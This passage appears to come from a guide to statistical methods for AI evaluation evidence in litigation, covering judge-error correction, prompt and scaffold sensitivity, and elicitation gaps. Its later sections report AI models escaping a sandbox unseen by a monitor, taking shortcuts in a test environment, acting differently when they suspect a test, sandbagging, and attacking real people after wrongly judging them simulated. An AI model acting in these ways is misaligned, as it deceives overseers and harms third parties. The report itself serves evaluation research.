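The two human graders cannot both have been right about the 69 outputs, so their average error rate on the full set was at least 12%. An expert who describes human labels as the "ground truth" should expect a question about this. People agree more on easier material. In a separate check by Gao, two annotators agreed on 75 of 80 outputs, but all of those outputs contained harmful text.

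Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that most judges were more consistent about violence than about regulated advice. One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that an AI model should not give such advice at all. Because that is a different standard of safety, more careful reading would not remove the disagreement.

All these error rates pool many kinds of request, so they don't show how well a judge would grade a nerve-agent recipe or attack code. A judge can recognize a threat of violence from its wording, but a recipe is dangerous only if the chemistry is right. Checking the judge's grades would require labels from chemists for the recipe and from security specialists for the code. Outputs can also mislead a judge, by accident or by design, and a judge that is accurate on ordinary outputs may not be accurate on these.

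### Correcting the score

Suppose that the hacking tasks ask for working attack code, so there is no hidden string to find, and an LLM judge read the 1,000 runs and marked 300 as successes. The previous section gave a formula for the rate a grader reports. Rearranged in terms of sensitivity and specificity, it gives the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

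This is the *Rogan–Gladen* correction, published in 1978. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) mentions recent applications to COVID-19. That history should help show general acceptance in a state that still requires it.

If the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.95, the corrected rate is 0.25/0.85, or 29.4%. The correction is small because the judge missed 29 of about 294 real successes but wrongly passed 35 failures, so the errors nearly cancel. If its sensitivity is only 0.65, the same 300 passing verdicts imply a true rate of 0.25/0.60, or 41.7%.

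Gao suggests the simpler correction of multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. For the HarmBench classifier, this gives 53% × 0.835, or 44%, close to the true 45%. But precision falls when harmful outputs are rarer. If only 5% of the outputs were harmful, the classifier would flag about 20%, and multiplying by 0.835 would give 17%, more than three times the true rate. The Rogan–Gladen formula would give 5% if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

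### The interval after correction

The corrected rate is less certain than the reported one, because the expert has only estimated the judge's error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for its variance. Write θ for the corrected rate, Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, N₁ and N₀ for the numbers of real successes and real failures that people labelled, and V for the variance of the reported rate:

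variance = [V + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/N₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/N₁] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

For the hacking tasks, V is 0.00178, the figure that allows for related tasks. If people labelled 100 successes and 100 failures, the two middle terms add 0.00024 and 0.00008. Dividing the total by 0.85² gives a variance of 0.0029 and a standard error of 5.4 points. The 95% margin is 10.6 points, so the interval runs from about 19% to 40%. Lee and colleagues recommend a slightly adjusted version for small samples, which gives almost the same result here.

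The next table applies the formula to the same 300 verdicts with different judges, each checked against 100 successes and 100 failures. The last row uses error rates close to those of the HarmBench classifier.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no grading error) | 1 | 30.0% | 22% to 38% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 29.4% | 19% to 40% |
| 0.65 | 0.95 | 41.7% | 26% to 57% |
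| 0.97 | 0.84 | 17.3% | 5% to 30% |

The margin of error for the model's performance on only these 200 tasks is 1.5 points before counting uncertainty about the judge. That uncertainty raises it to 4.5 points, so the judge is the largest source of error for this narrower claim.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the true rate. With a judge of sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, the ordinary confidence interval around the raw score almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of that rate where the judge's errors canceled out. The corrected interval contained it close to 95% of the time.

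Human labelers need to review outputs the judge didn't flag as well as those it did. Checking only the flagged outputs is a common shortcut, but it measures the judge's precision, not how many successes it missed. At a true success rate of 29.4%, finding 100 real successes in a random sample would take about 340 labels.

### Prediction-powered estimates

*Prediction-powered inference* uses the labels differently. Experts label a random sample of the outputs, and the analyst measures how much the judge overcounts in that sample and subtracts the excess:

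estimate = judge's rate on the unlabelled outputs − (judge's rate on the sample − experts' rate on the sample)

Suppose the judge marks 30% of the unlabelled runs as successes. In a sample of 200 runs that experts also labelled, the judge marks 60 as successes and the experts mark 58. The judge overcounts by one percentage point in the sample, so the corrected estimate is 29%.

A tuned version starts from the experts' rate and decides how much to rely on the judge:

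estimate = experts' rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the unlabelled outputs − judge's rate on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The analyst chooses the λ that minimizes the variance, so a poor judge has little influence.

Chen and colleagues proved that in large samples the basic prediction-powered method has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction. The Rogan–Gladen formula uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, then divides by a number below one, which magnifies uncertainty. The prediction-powered methods also use the labels as direct evidence of the success rate. In the hacking example, 200 independent random labels would give a margin of about 9 points instead of 10.6.

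This method needs a stronger assumption, that the labelled sample has the same mix of successes and failures as the rest of the outputs. If an expert used the balanced set of 100 successes and 100 failures, the judge would miss 10 successes and wrongly pass 5 failures. It would seem to undercount by 2.5 points, and the estimate would be 32.5% instead of 29.4%. Lee and colleagues show that such a difference in the mix does not bias the Rogan–Gladen correction, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both sets.

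Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, offer a third method for when human labels are scarce. It estimates the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping the error rates within a plausible range estimated from the labels. The best version reduced the average squared error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The method accepts some bias to reduce variance, which might be worthwhile in research but would give an opposing expert something to attack.

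### When experts should grade the outputs themselves

If people have to label 200 outputs anyway, they could simply report the rate they found without using a judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels, assuming the judge can grade an unlimited number of outputs. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, and even then the judge helps only when the true rate is in a middle range. When both are 90%, that range is 17% to 83%, and when both are 95%, it is 6% to 94%.

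Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. None was good enough, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On an easier set, even the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

The LLM judge adds little in the hacking example, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 200 related tasks. If security specialists graded one run of each task themselves, the margin of error would be about 8.8 points. They would label 200 runs instead of the roughly 340 needed to find 100 real successes, and the expert would not have to defend the use of an LLM judge.

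Correction hardly works for rare outputs. If a model produces attack code in 1 of every 1,000 responses, a judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.95 will flag about 51 responses in 1,000, of which about one is real. By chance it might flag only 30, and the correction formula would then give an impossible rate of −2.4%. Having people read every flagged response would be better, since it is manageable at this scale and removes the false alarms.

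Harmful outputs that the grader missed also weaken a clean result. After 520 trials with no harmful output, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is 0.57% if the grader misses nothing. If the grader finds only 65% of harmful outputs, dividing by 0.65 raises the limit to 0.88%. With the Qwen2.5-7B judge in Gao's study, which found 17.4% of harmful outputs, the limit would be 3.3%. A developer who reports a clean result without the grader's sensitivity leaves out a number that could raise the limit several times over.

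### When correction fails

The denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless outputs equally often. When J is close to zero, small errors in the formula's inputs produce large errors in the corrected rate.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured J for two judges that graded answers to ordinary exam questions:

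| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3 12B's answers | J on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Mistral Large was barely better than chance at grading Gemma 3's biology answers, and the 95% interval for its J included zero. With a J of 0.09, the 8.3-point sampling margin in the hacking example would grow to about 90 points before counting uncertainty about J, so no correction could make the score usable. These questions were not about dangerous biology, but the results are a reason to check a judge on the subject in dispute rather than rely on its accuracy in other subjects.

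The table also shows that a judge's accuracy can change with the model it grades. In biology, both judges were much better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma's. An expert who measured a judge's errors on one model and used them to correct the other's scores would get a wrong estimate, possibly with a narrow interval around it. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, sharing a correction this way produced a confident estimate that the worse model was better. In his simulations, when J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction was worse than leaving the scores uncorrected.

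The same thing could happen in the hacking example. Suppose the expert checked the judge on an older model, where its sensitivity was 90%, but the model in the lawsuit writes less familiar attack code and the judge detects only 65% of it. The expert would report 29.4%, with an interval from 19% to 40%. The correct estimate would be 41.7%, which is outside that interval. The expert can fix this by labeling outputs from the model in the lawsuit.

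Correction also fails if the human labels are wrong, because every formula here treats them as the truth. Suppose a judge is perfect, but the people who check it mislabel 12% of successes and 12% of failures. That is the lowest average error rate that the disagreement in Yoon and colleagues' study allows. On a set with equal numbers of successes and failures, the judge would appear to have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.88, and the formula would change an accurate score of 30% to 23.7%.

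More labels would only make the wrong correction more precise. Having several experts label each output, with written criteria and a rule for settling disagreements, would remove some careless mistakes. If graders may answer "unsure", the expert reporting the rate must also say how those answers count. The Maryland court faced the same dispute over inconclusive firearms comparisons. If the experts labeling the outputs disagree about what counts as working attack code, there may be no single correct rate. The expert reporting the rate could then calculate it under each definition and show the court how much the results differ.

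## How much do prompts and test setup change the result?

In the hacking example, all 1,000 runs used the same instructions, scaffold and time limit. The model might have scored differently on the same tasks with differently worded instructions or more time. None of the margins calculated so far covers this, because results from one wording don't show how the model would do with another.

The effect of prompts and test setup depends on the model and the test. Changing a prompt's punctuation could lower some older models' scores by dozens of points. With newer models, careful rewording often moves the average score by only a point or two, but a different scaffold can still move it by about ten.

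### Why wording matters when the task is the same

Before a model processes a *prompt* (the text that tells it what to do), software splits the text into tokens. An extra space or a capital letter can change where the splits fall, and *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) notes that these differences carry through the whole computation. They slightly change the probabilities of the possible answers, which may be enough to reverse their order if two were nearly tied.

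Several studies cited in *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that the order of the options in a multiple-choice question can also affect a model's answer. A model that is unsure may favour a particular letter or position, so moving the right answer from B to D can change whether the model picks it.

The answer format can change a score even if the model's answer stays the same. A scoring program built to read a single letter may mark a full sentence wrong, even if the sentence names the right option. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested four models on seven tasks with five families of output format, for 140,000 responses in all. Much of the difference in accuracy came from whether the program could read the answer, which is a grading error that a better grader would remove.

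### From the early measurements to current models

Sclar and colleagues published the best-known early figures in 2023, after changing only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, spacing and separators. The accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B varied by up to 76 points between formats, according to the summary in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). For OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the largest spread was 56 points, but the median spread across 53 tasks was 6.4 points.

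In 2024 Mizrahi and colleagues tested how rewording instructions affects results, using 20 models, 39 tasks and more than 6.5 million test instances. Rewording changed the models' scores and which models ranked highest, according to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026). The researchers called for evaluators to test with many prompts.

Some of this early sensitivity probably came from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions in 12 prompt templates. When a program scored Google's Gemma 2 on school science questions using the probabilities it assigned to the options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When an LLM judge read the model's written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. A well-designed fixed check for mathematics answers gave similarly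 stable scores, so stable scores don't require an LLM judge.

Romanou and colleagues tested more capable models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5, both from 2025. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests without changing the right answers. The table gives the points each model lost under the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over the six tests:

| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B |
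|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, split or merged words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the question | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Rewording | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

The two newer models are far less sensitive to stray punctuation than Llama, a small model from 2024, but typos still lower their scores by several points. The figures may be somewhat too high because the researchers ran each prompt once and took the largest drop in each group, which will partly reflect chance. GPT-5 might also have done better with its normal amount of reasoning. The last row is probably the most relevant to a hacking test with carefully written instructions, while the first row matters more for predicting how the model responds to customers who type carelessly.

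Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, report much more alarming numbers. They tested eight open models with about 20 rewordings per problem. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93.4% of a set of school mathematics problems in the original wording, but only 38.2% in every wording. Its score on each individual wording could still be much higher than 38.2%. For example, a model with an independent 95% chance of being right on each of 20 wordings would get all 20 right only 36% of the time, but would still average about 95% on each wording. The result also depends partly on the language models that wrote, checked and graded the rewordings. When the researchers replaced all three, the average share of problems that went from right to wrong under at least one rewording fell from 45.9% to 34.0%.

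Hua and colleagues' data fit this explanation. People graded one model's answers to 50 advanced science questions, each asked with 12 prompt templates. Only 52% of the questions got the same grade under every template. The overall scores barely moved, because the changes on individual questions mostly cancelled out.

An expert can be fairly confident about a model's average score and still not know how the model would respond to one particular request. This matters if an attacker can keep rewording a request. In Thakur and colleagues' study, the small model Mistral-7B solved 9.0% of a set of hard mathematics problems in their original wording, but it solved 46.6% of them in at least one wording.

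An expert also can't take a figure for prompt sensitivity from one test and apply it to another. In *FIN-bench-v2* (2025), a set of tests in Finnish, five versions of the prompt often gave similar scores, but on one reading test the average score ranged from about 37% to 57%. Agents may be more sensitive than models that answer single questions. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarizes tests of 14 leading models, in which agents often handled real technical faults but failed when a tester phrased the same instructions differently. None of these studies tested reworded hacking or weapons tasks, so any estimate of the effect on those tasks is a guess.

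### Tools, scaffolds, limits and versions

A test's setup is everything around the model except the task and its wording. For an agent, the scaffold is usually the most important part because it controls what the model sees and when an attempt ends, as *MedicalHarness* (2026) notes.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports differences of ten points or more on Terminal-Bench 2.0 as well. Terminal-Bench may be a better guide to hacking tests because its tasks are done at a computer's command line.

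The scaffold matters much less in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which ran newer models with three scaffolds each. For two of the models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, only one of six comparisons between scaffolds showed a significant difference, of 1.7 points. Across all the models, the scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, which could still correspond to a standard deviation of up to 2.7 points in the overall score. Thirteen attempts also failed because the grader crashed, as two of the scaffolds used a different version of a software component from the grader's.

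Small tests can exaggerate such differences. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by 27 points, but the test had only 15 tasks, so the difference was four tasks. Repeating a test without changing anything moved a score by two tasks. Hardy and colleagues found that a scaffold can also change *which* tasks a model solves without improving its overall score. Two experts could then agree on a model's success rate but disagree about whether it can carry out the attack in the lawsuit.

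A developer may update a model without changing its name. AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the earlier version completed the attack in three of ten attempts and the newer one in six. With so few attempts, two versions that both had a 45% success rate would differ by at least three successes about 26% of the time. The newer version was also the first model to complete an attack on a second, industrial network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. That is better evidence that it had improved.

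The same version of a model can behave differently depending on which company runs it. *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators written by the government testing bodies in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that providers may compress a model or limit how much text it can take in. It tells evaluators to record the provider, the model version and whether safeguards were on.

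### The December 2026 network test

AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra shows how much a conclusion can depend on the setup. Both models took control of Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network, in every completed run.

This shows that the models could do it without human help. AISI had deliberately left a weak route into its earlier networks but not into this one, so the models had to find their own. GPT-6.2 Astra was also reliable, succeeding in all 12 attempts. That gives a one-sided 95% lower limit of 78% on its success rate under the test conditions. But all 12 runs were on one network, so they provide no information about its success rate on others.

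The conditions also differed from those of a real attack with the public product. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describe the main differences:

| Condition in the test | Probable effect on the success rate |
|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards switched off | Higher |
| Automated protection, but nobody watching for intruders or responding | Higher |
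| Access to internal systems from the start, because of a setup error | Higher |
| One Windows protection off, and no updates from September 2026 or later | Higher |
| No internet access | Lower |
| No human guiding the model | Lower |
| Small network without cloud services or real users | Unclear |

AISI had meant the models to start outside the protected part of the network, but a setup error put them roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold, though without any login credentials. The result is therefore not evidence that the models can break in from outside. The next version of the test will have a separate starting point for each situation. Until somebody repeats the test, changing one condition at a time, the directions in the table are only reasonable guesses, and nobody knows how large any of the effects are.

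AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models might have achieved more with a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human partner. It is a floor for what the models can do in this environment, but not for what a customer could do with the public version, since the safeguards might stop an attack that succeeded here.

The time allowed also affected the results. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to succeed, and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6. If AISI had stopped every run after 12 hours, at least half of each model's successes would have been recorded as failures. Another evaluator with a shorter time limit could have accurately reported that GPT-6 Astra usually failed.

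AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI says it tightened the safeguards for the launch. A plaintiff harmed with the help of the public version would need evidence that the two versions have the same underlying abilities and that the safeguards would have let the requests through. Without that evidence, a judge could find the kind of analytical gap that led the court to exclude the experts in *Joiner*.

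### One protocol or a sample of several

An evaluator can use the same wording and setup throughout, and the result then describes performance under that protocol. This is often the right choice for comparing two models or for testing a product exactly as the defendant sold it. But a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. Romanou and colleagues found that a single type of change to the prompts altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases.

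The alternative is to test the model with several wordings of the instructions and include the variation in results between them in the interval. The expert can then make a claim about the model's success rate with instructions of this kind, much as the wider margin in the hacking example covered similar tasks.

Suppose scores in the hacking example have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points across prompt wordings, which is a variance of 0.0016. The expert divides this variance by the number of wordings used and adds the result to 0.00178, the variance that already allows for related tasks. The last column also corrects for the errors of the LLM judge from the previous section (sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.95).

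| Wordings used, and what the expert claims | Variance | 95% margin | Margin after correcting for the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, and the claim covers only that wording | 0.00178 | 8.3 points | 10.6 points |
| One, but the claim covers similar wordings | 0.00338 | 11.4 points | 14.0 points |
| Ten, and the claim covers similar wordings | 0.00194 | 8.6 points | 11.0 points |

Using ten wordings nearly eliminates the extra error, and it doesn't have to add any runs. The tester can run each task once with each of five of the ten wordings, so that every wording gets 100 of the 1,000 runs. Running a single wording more often would not reduce the extra error.

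The effect of allowing for other wordings is larger if the claim is only about these 200 tasks. The margin for that claim was 1.5 points before any correction for the judge, and allowing for other wordings raises it to 8.0 points with one wording and 2.9 with ten.

An expert who tested only one wording can't calculate the 4-point standard deviation between wordings from the results, and would have to assume a figure or take one from another study. Even ten wordings give only a rough estimate: if the standard deviation appears to be 4 points after allowing for chance differences between runs, its 95% interval is about 3 to 7 points. Hacking scores in studies like Hua and colleagues' might vary less than this, and scores on long agent tasks might vary more.

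The expert also has to say which wordings count as similar. Ten versions written by one person or one language model may be so alike that testing them underestimates how much results vary with wording. Asking ten security specialists to write instructions independently from the same description would give a better sample.

Averaging over every part of the setup makes less sense. If a model succeeds 90% of the time with safeguards off and never with them on, the average of 45% isn't the success rate in either condition. The expert should report results separately for each such condition and each model version, because the lawsuit probably concerns only one of them.

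### Choosing the best prompt

A tester may reasonably try several wordings to find out what the model can do, but it is a mistake to pick the wording with the highest score and report that same score as its success rate. The next section considers how far trying several wordings can raise a score.

Suppose a tester runs each of ten wordings once on all 200 hacking tasks, and the average score is 30%. Real differences between wordings have the same standard deviation of 4 points, and chance differences between runs have a standard deviation of 1.7 points. The highest-scoring wording will then score about 36.7% on average. About 5.6 of the extra 6.7 points are a real advantage of that wording, and the other 1.1 are luck that would disappear in a rerun. With only 40 tasks, the highest-scoring wording would score about 38.6% on average, and 4.2 of the extra 8.6 points would be luck.

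A party that wanted a low number could do the same in reverse. From the 200-task test, a plaintiff could report about 37% and a developer about 23% for the same model, each with genuine records to support its figure.

A *held-out set* prevents the error due to luck. The tester sets some tasks aside, chooses the prompt wording using the others, and reports the score on the tasks set aside. The best-practice guide calls failing to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in drawing out a model's abilities. As a rule of thumb, it recommends using a few items for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score.

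In the hacking example, keeping 50 of the 200 tasks for the final score would raise the margin from 8.3 to 16.5 points. If 40 tasks are enough to choose a wording, the tester can keep the other 160 for the final score, which gives a margin of about 9 points. The tester should put each family of related tasks entirely in one set. Otherwise, a wording that happened to suit one kind of software flaw would be tested on the same flaw again in the held-out set, and some of the bias would remain.

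The held-out score is an unbiased estimate for the *chosen* wording, which still scores higher than a typical one. That may be the right figure if the lawsuit concerns a determined attacker who would also have searched for a good prompt. For an ordinary customer, the average over the ten wordings is more relevant. An opposing expert can check which figure was reported only if the tester kept the scores for the discarded wordings.

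## How far can a test fall short of what a model can do?

In the hacking example, the best of ten prompt wordings had a real advantage of about 5.6 points over the average one. Another wording, a better scaffold, a longer time limit or further training might have raised the score further. *Elicitation* means drawing out a model's abilities in these ways, and the *elicitation gap* is the difference between the model's performance on a test and the best it could achieve.

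On software tests, a single improvement to the setup has raised scores by anywhere from almost nothing to ten points or more. Nobody can measure the whole gap, because nobody knows the best a model could do. A low score or a clean result shows that the model failed under the test's conditions, but concluding that it would also fail under better conditions requires other evidence.

### An error that more runs cannot shrink

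Let s(e) be the model's success rate with setup e, which covers the prompt, the tools, the time limit and any extra training. Then:

elicitation gap = highest s(e) over all the setups allowed − s(setup used in the test)

The gap between a model's best score under any allowed setup and the score the tester measured can't be negative, because the tester's own setup is one of those allowed. A poor setup therefore only lowers the score, while luck in the choice of tasks can raise or lower it.

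Suppose the model in the example could solve 45% of such tasks with a better scaffold and more time. The 95% interval from the 200 tasks, 21.7% to 38.3%, does not include that figure. Testing 2,000 tasks from 400 families would cut the margin from 8.3 points to 2.6 and give an interval from 27.4% to 32.6%, but it would not bring the estimate closer to 45%.

If another tester later reaches 45%, the first tester learns that the gap was at least 15 points. It could be 30 points, because a third tester might score even higher.

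The size of the gap also depends on which ways of using or modifying the model are counted. An ordinary subscriber can change the prompt and try again, while someone who has downloaded the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can also retrain it. With enough retraining, a large model could probably learn most tasks, and its score would then reflect the training more than the original model. An expert describing the gap therefore has to state whose best effort the test result is being compared with.

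### What holds a score down

Missing information can lower a model's test results more than a short time limit does. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, a coding agent had to find and operate specialist scientific models published by other researchers. The information the agent received affected its results more than the time limit or the size of the underlying model did. Asking it to verify its answer barely changed how it checked its work, but giving it a dedicated verification tool changed this substantially. Someone testing a model's hacking ability who only adds "check your work" to the prompt might wrongly conclude that the model can't catch its own mistakes.

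A better scaffold can make up for a weaker model. *Is the cheap model good enough?* (Bennett, 2026) reports results for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a small and cheap model, on the 100 newest hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The model scored 84.2 without the new scaffold and 93.0 with it. The scaffold, which divided the work between a manager and workers, cut the failure rate by more than half without retraining. Claude Fable 5 scored 90.4 in a single call, at about ten times the cost. The 2.6-point difference between the two models means little on 100 problems, and Fable 5 might also have improved with the scaffold.

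In 2024 the independent evaluation organisation METR found that changes in elicitation made a bigger difference than changes of model version on some agent tasks, according to *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026). *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that improving the software around an agent can raise test scores, but the gains were unreliable and did not transfer consistently, so an expert can't add a standard correction to every score.

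Too small a computing budget can make a model fail a task it could otherwise complete, as a short time limit would have done in AISI's network test. Budgets have become more important as developers have built models that work through many intermediate steps before answering. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say in the *International AI Safety Report* that this extra computing has led to particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. In the experiments with scientific models, however, more time helped only if the agent had enough information or a capable enough underlying model.

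A test can understate what a model can do if it counts refusals as failures. In one AISI experiment, Claude Mythos 5.2 had to escape from a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach, without alerting a monitor. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that the model succeeded in 45% of the attempts it carried out in the weakest sandbox. That figure excludes refusals, which made up 64% of all the model's runs, even though this was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. If the model refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, counting refusals as failures would have reduced the 45% to about 16%. The lower figure may better predict what that version would do if somebody simply asked, but an attacker who could get past the refusals would succeed closer to 45% of the time.

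Testers may also leave out *fine-tuning*, which is further training on the task. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't withdraw them, and an attacker can fine-tune the model. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore argues that developers of such models should test with fine-tuning before release. If customers can use a model only through the developer's own service, the developer can keep monitoring what they get it to do.

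### Published studies of weaker models

An expert may rely on published research instead of running a new test, but that research often understates what models can do too. In an audit first released in May 2026, Gringras and Salahshoor examined studies of language models in medicine, law, programming, education and scientific reasoning. They used a language model to screen 112,303 candidate papers, mostly published between 2022 and April 2026, and 18,574 qualified.

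Researchers compared the best model tested in each paper with the best model available at the time of the test. They measured the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale from the research group Epoch AI that combines many tests and on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about four points a year.

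The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with readable full texts gave the date of the test. For the rest, the audit assumed a date about six months before publication. Other assumptions give very different results:

| When the researchers ran the test | Median gap in index points |
|---|---|
| On the day of publication, if the paper gives no date | 14.84 |
| Six months earlier, if the paper gives no date | 10.45 |
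| A year earlier, if the paper gives no date | 3.83 |
| Only the 746 usable papers that give a date | 3.52 |

The papers also gave little detail about how the models were set up. Only 21.2% of the full texts on models with an optional reasoning mode disclosed whether it was on, and only 5.6% of those on models that can use tools disclosed whether the model had any. Of 3,052 papers, 36 disclosed every setting that applied. Yet about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general. A witness who cites such a paper to show that "AI cannot do this" may be relying on a test of an old model without tools.

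Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how these choices might add up on SWE-Bench-Verified, the software repair test. They start from a published score of 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and apply nine downgrades, ending at 9.9%. The first three downgrades use measured results, but each also switches to an older model. The other six are estimates. The 71-point drop is therefore not a measured elicitation gap for any one model.

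The audit did not rerun any of the studies, so it can't show that newer models would have changed their conclusions. It also doesn't cover the tests that developers and government institutes run on their newest models. And an old study may be the right evidence in a lawsuit about an old product.

### When a model recognises a test

A model could behave differently if it realizes it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected before release. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026), AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in one pre-release test. An *alignment evaluation* examines how a model chooses to behave, not what it can do.

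The 96% figure doesn't show that the model behaved differently. A model can consider that it may be in a test, then either reject the idea or accept it and act as it otherwise would. The figure also leaves few runs for comparison, since only 20 in 500 would contain no such thought, and those might involve unusual tasks. To measure the effect, a tester has to change the cues that suggest a test and see whether the results change.

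OpenAI has compared safety evaluations with real use for agents that run into warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that telling an agent about the evaluation made no significant difference unless it was also told the objective. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the objective moved success rates substantially in opposite directions. All six models also did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use, so these tests made the models look less safe than they were.

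*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports another large effect, from an experiment that placed Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment built to tempt it into cheating. One line was added to the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The share of runs with a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, compared with a drop from 57% to 53% for the earlier Fable 5.1. The author calls the work tentative, and the chart covers a single environment. The added line also told the model what the benchmark measured, so the result may agree with Hsu and Arnesen's finding about objectives.

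Developers' own figures can be hard to interpret. Anthropic had a judge score transcripts of Mythos 5.2's behaviour for signs that the model treated a situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts scored high enough to count, but that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 scored 60% for evaluation awareness in research by Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore. That score similarly doesn't show how many points the model would gain or lose on a hacking test.

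These studies are mostly about how safely or honestly a model behaves. For a capability evaluation, the concern is whether the model solves fewer tasks when it suspects a test. In the hacking example, a tester could run each of the 200 tasks five times with obvious signs of a test and five times without. With the same within-task variance as before, this would detect a difference of about three points on these tasks 80% of the time. But if the model recognised both versions as tests, the difference would be close to zero even if recognition strongly affected its behaviour.

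A model can also be wrong about being in a test. During an AISI hacking evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

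### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. According to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI reported in December 2025 that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted, but that it had no evidence yet of them trying to do so spontaneously.

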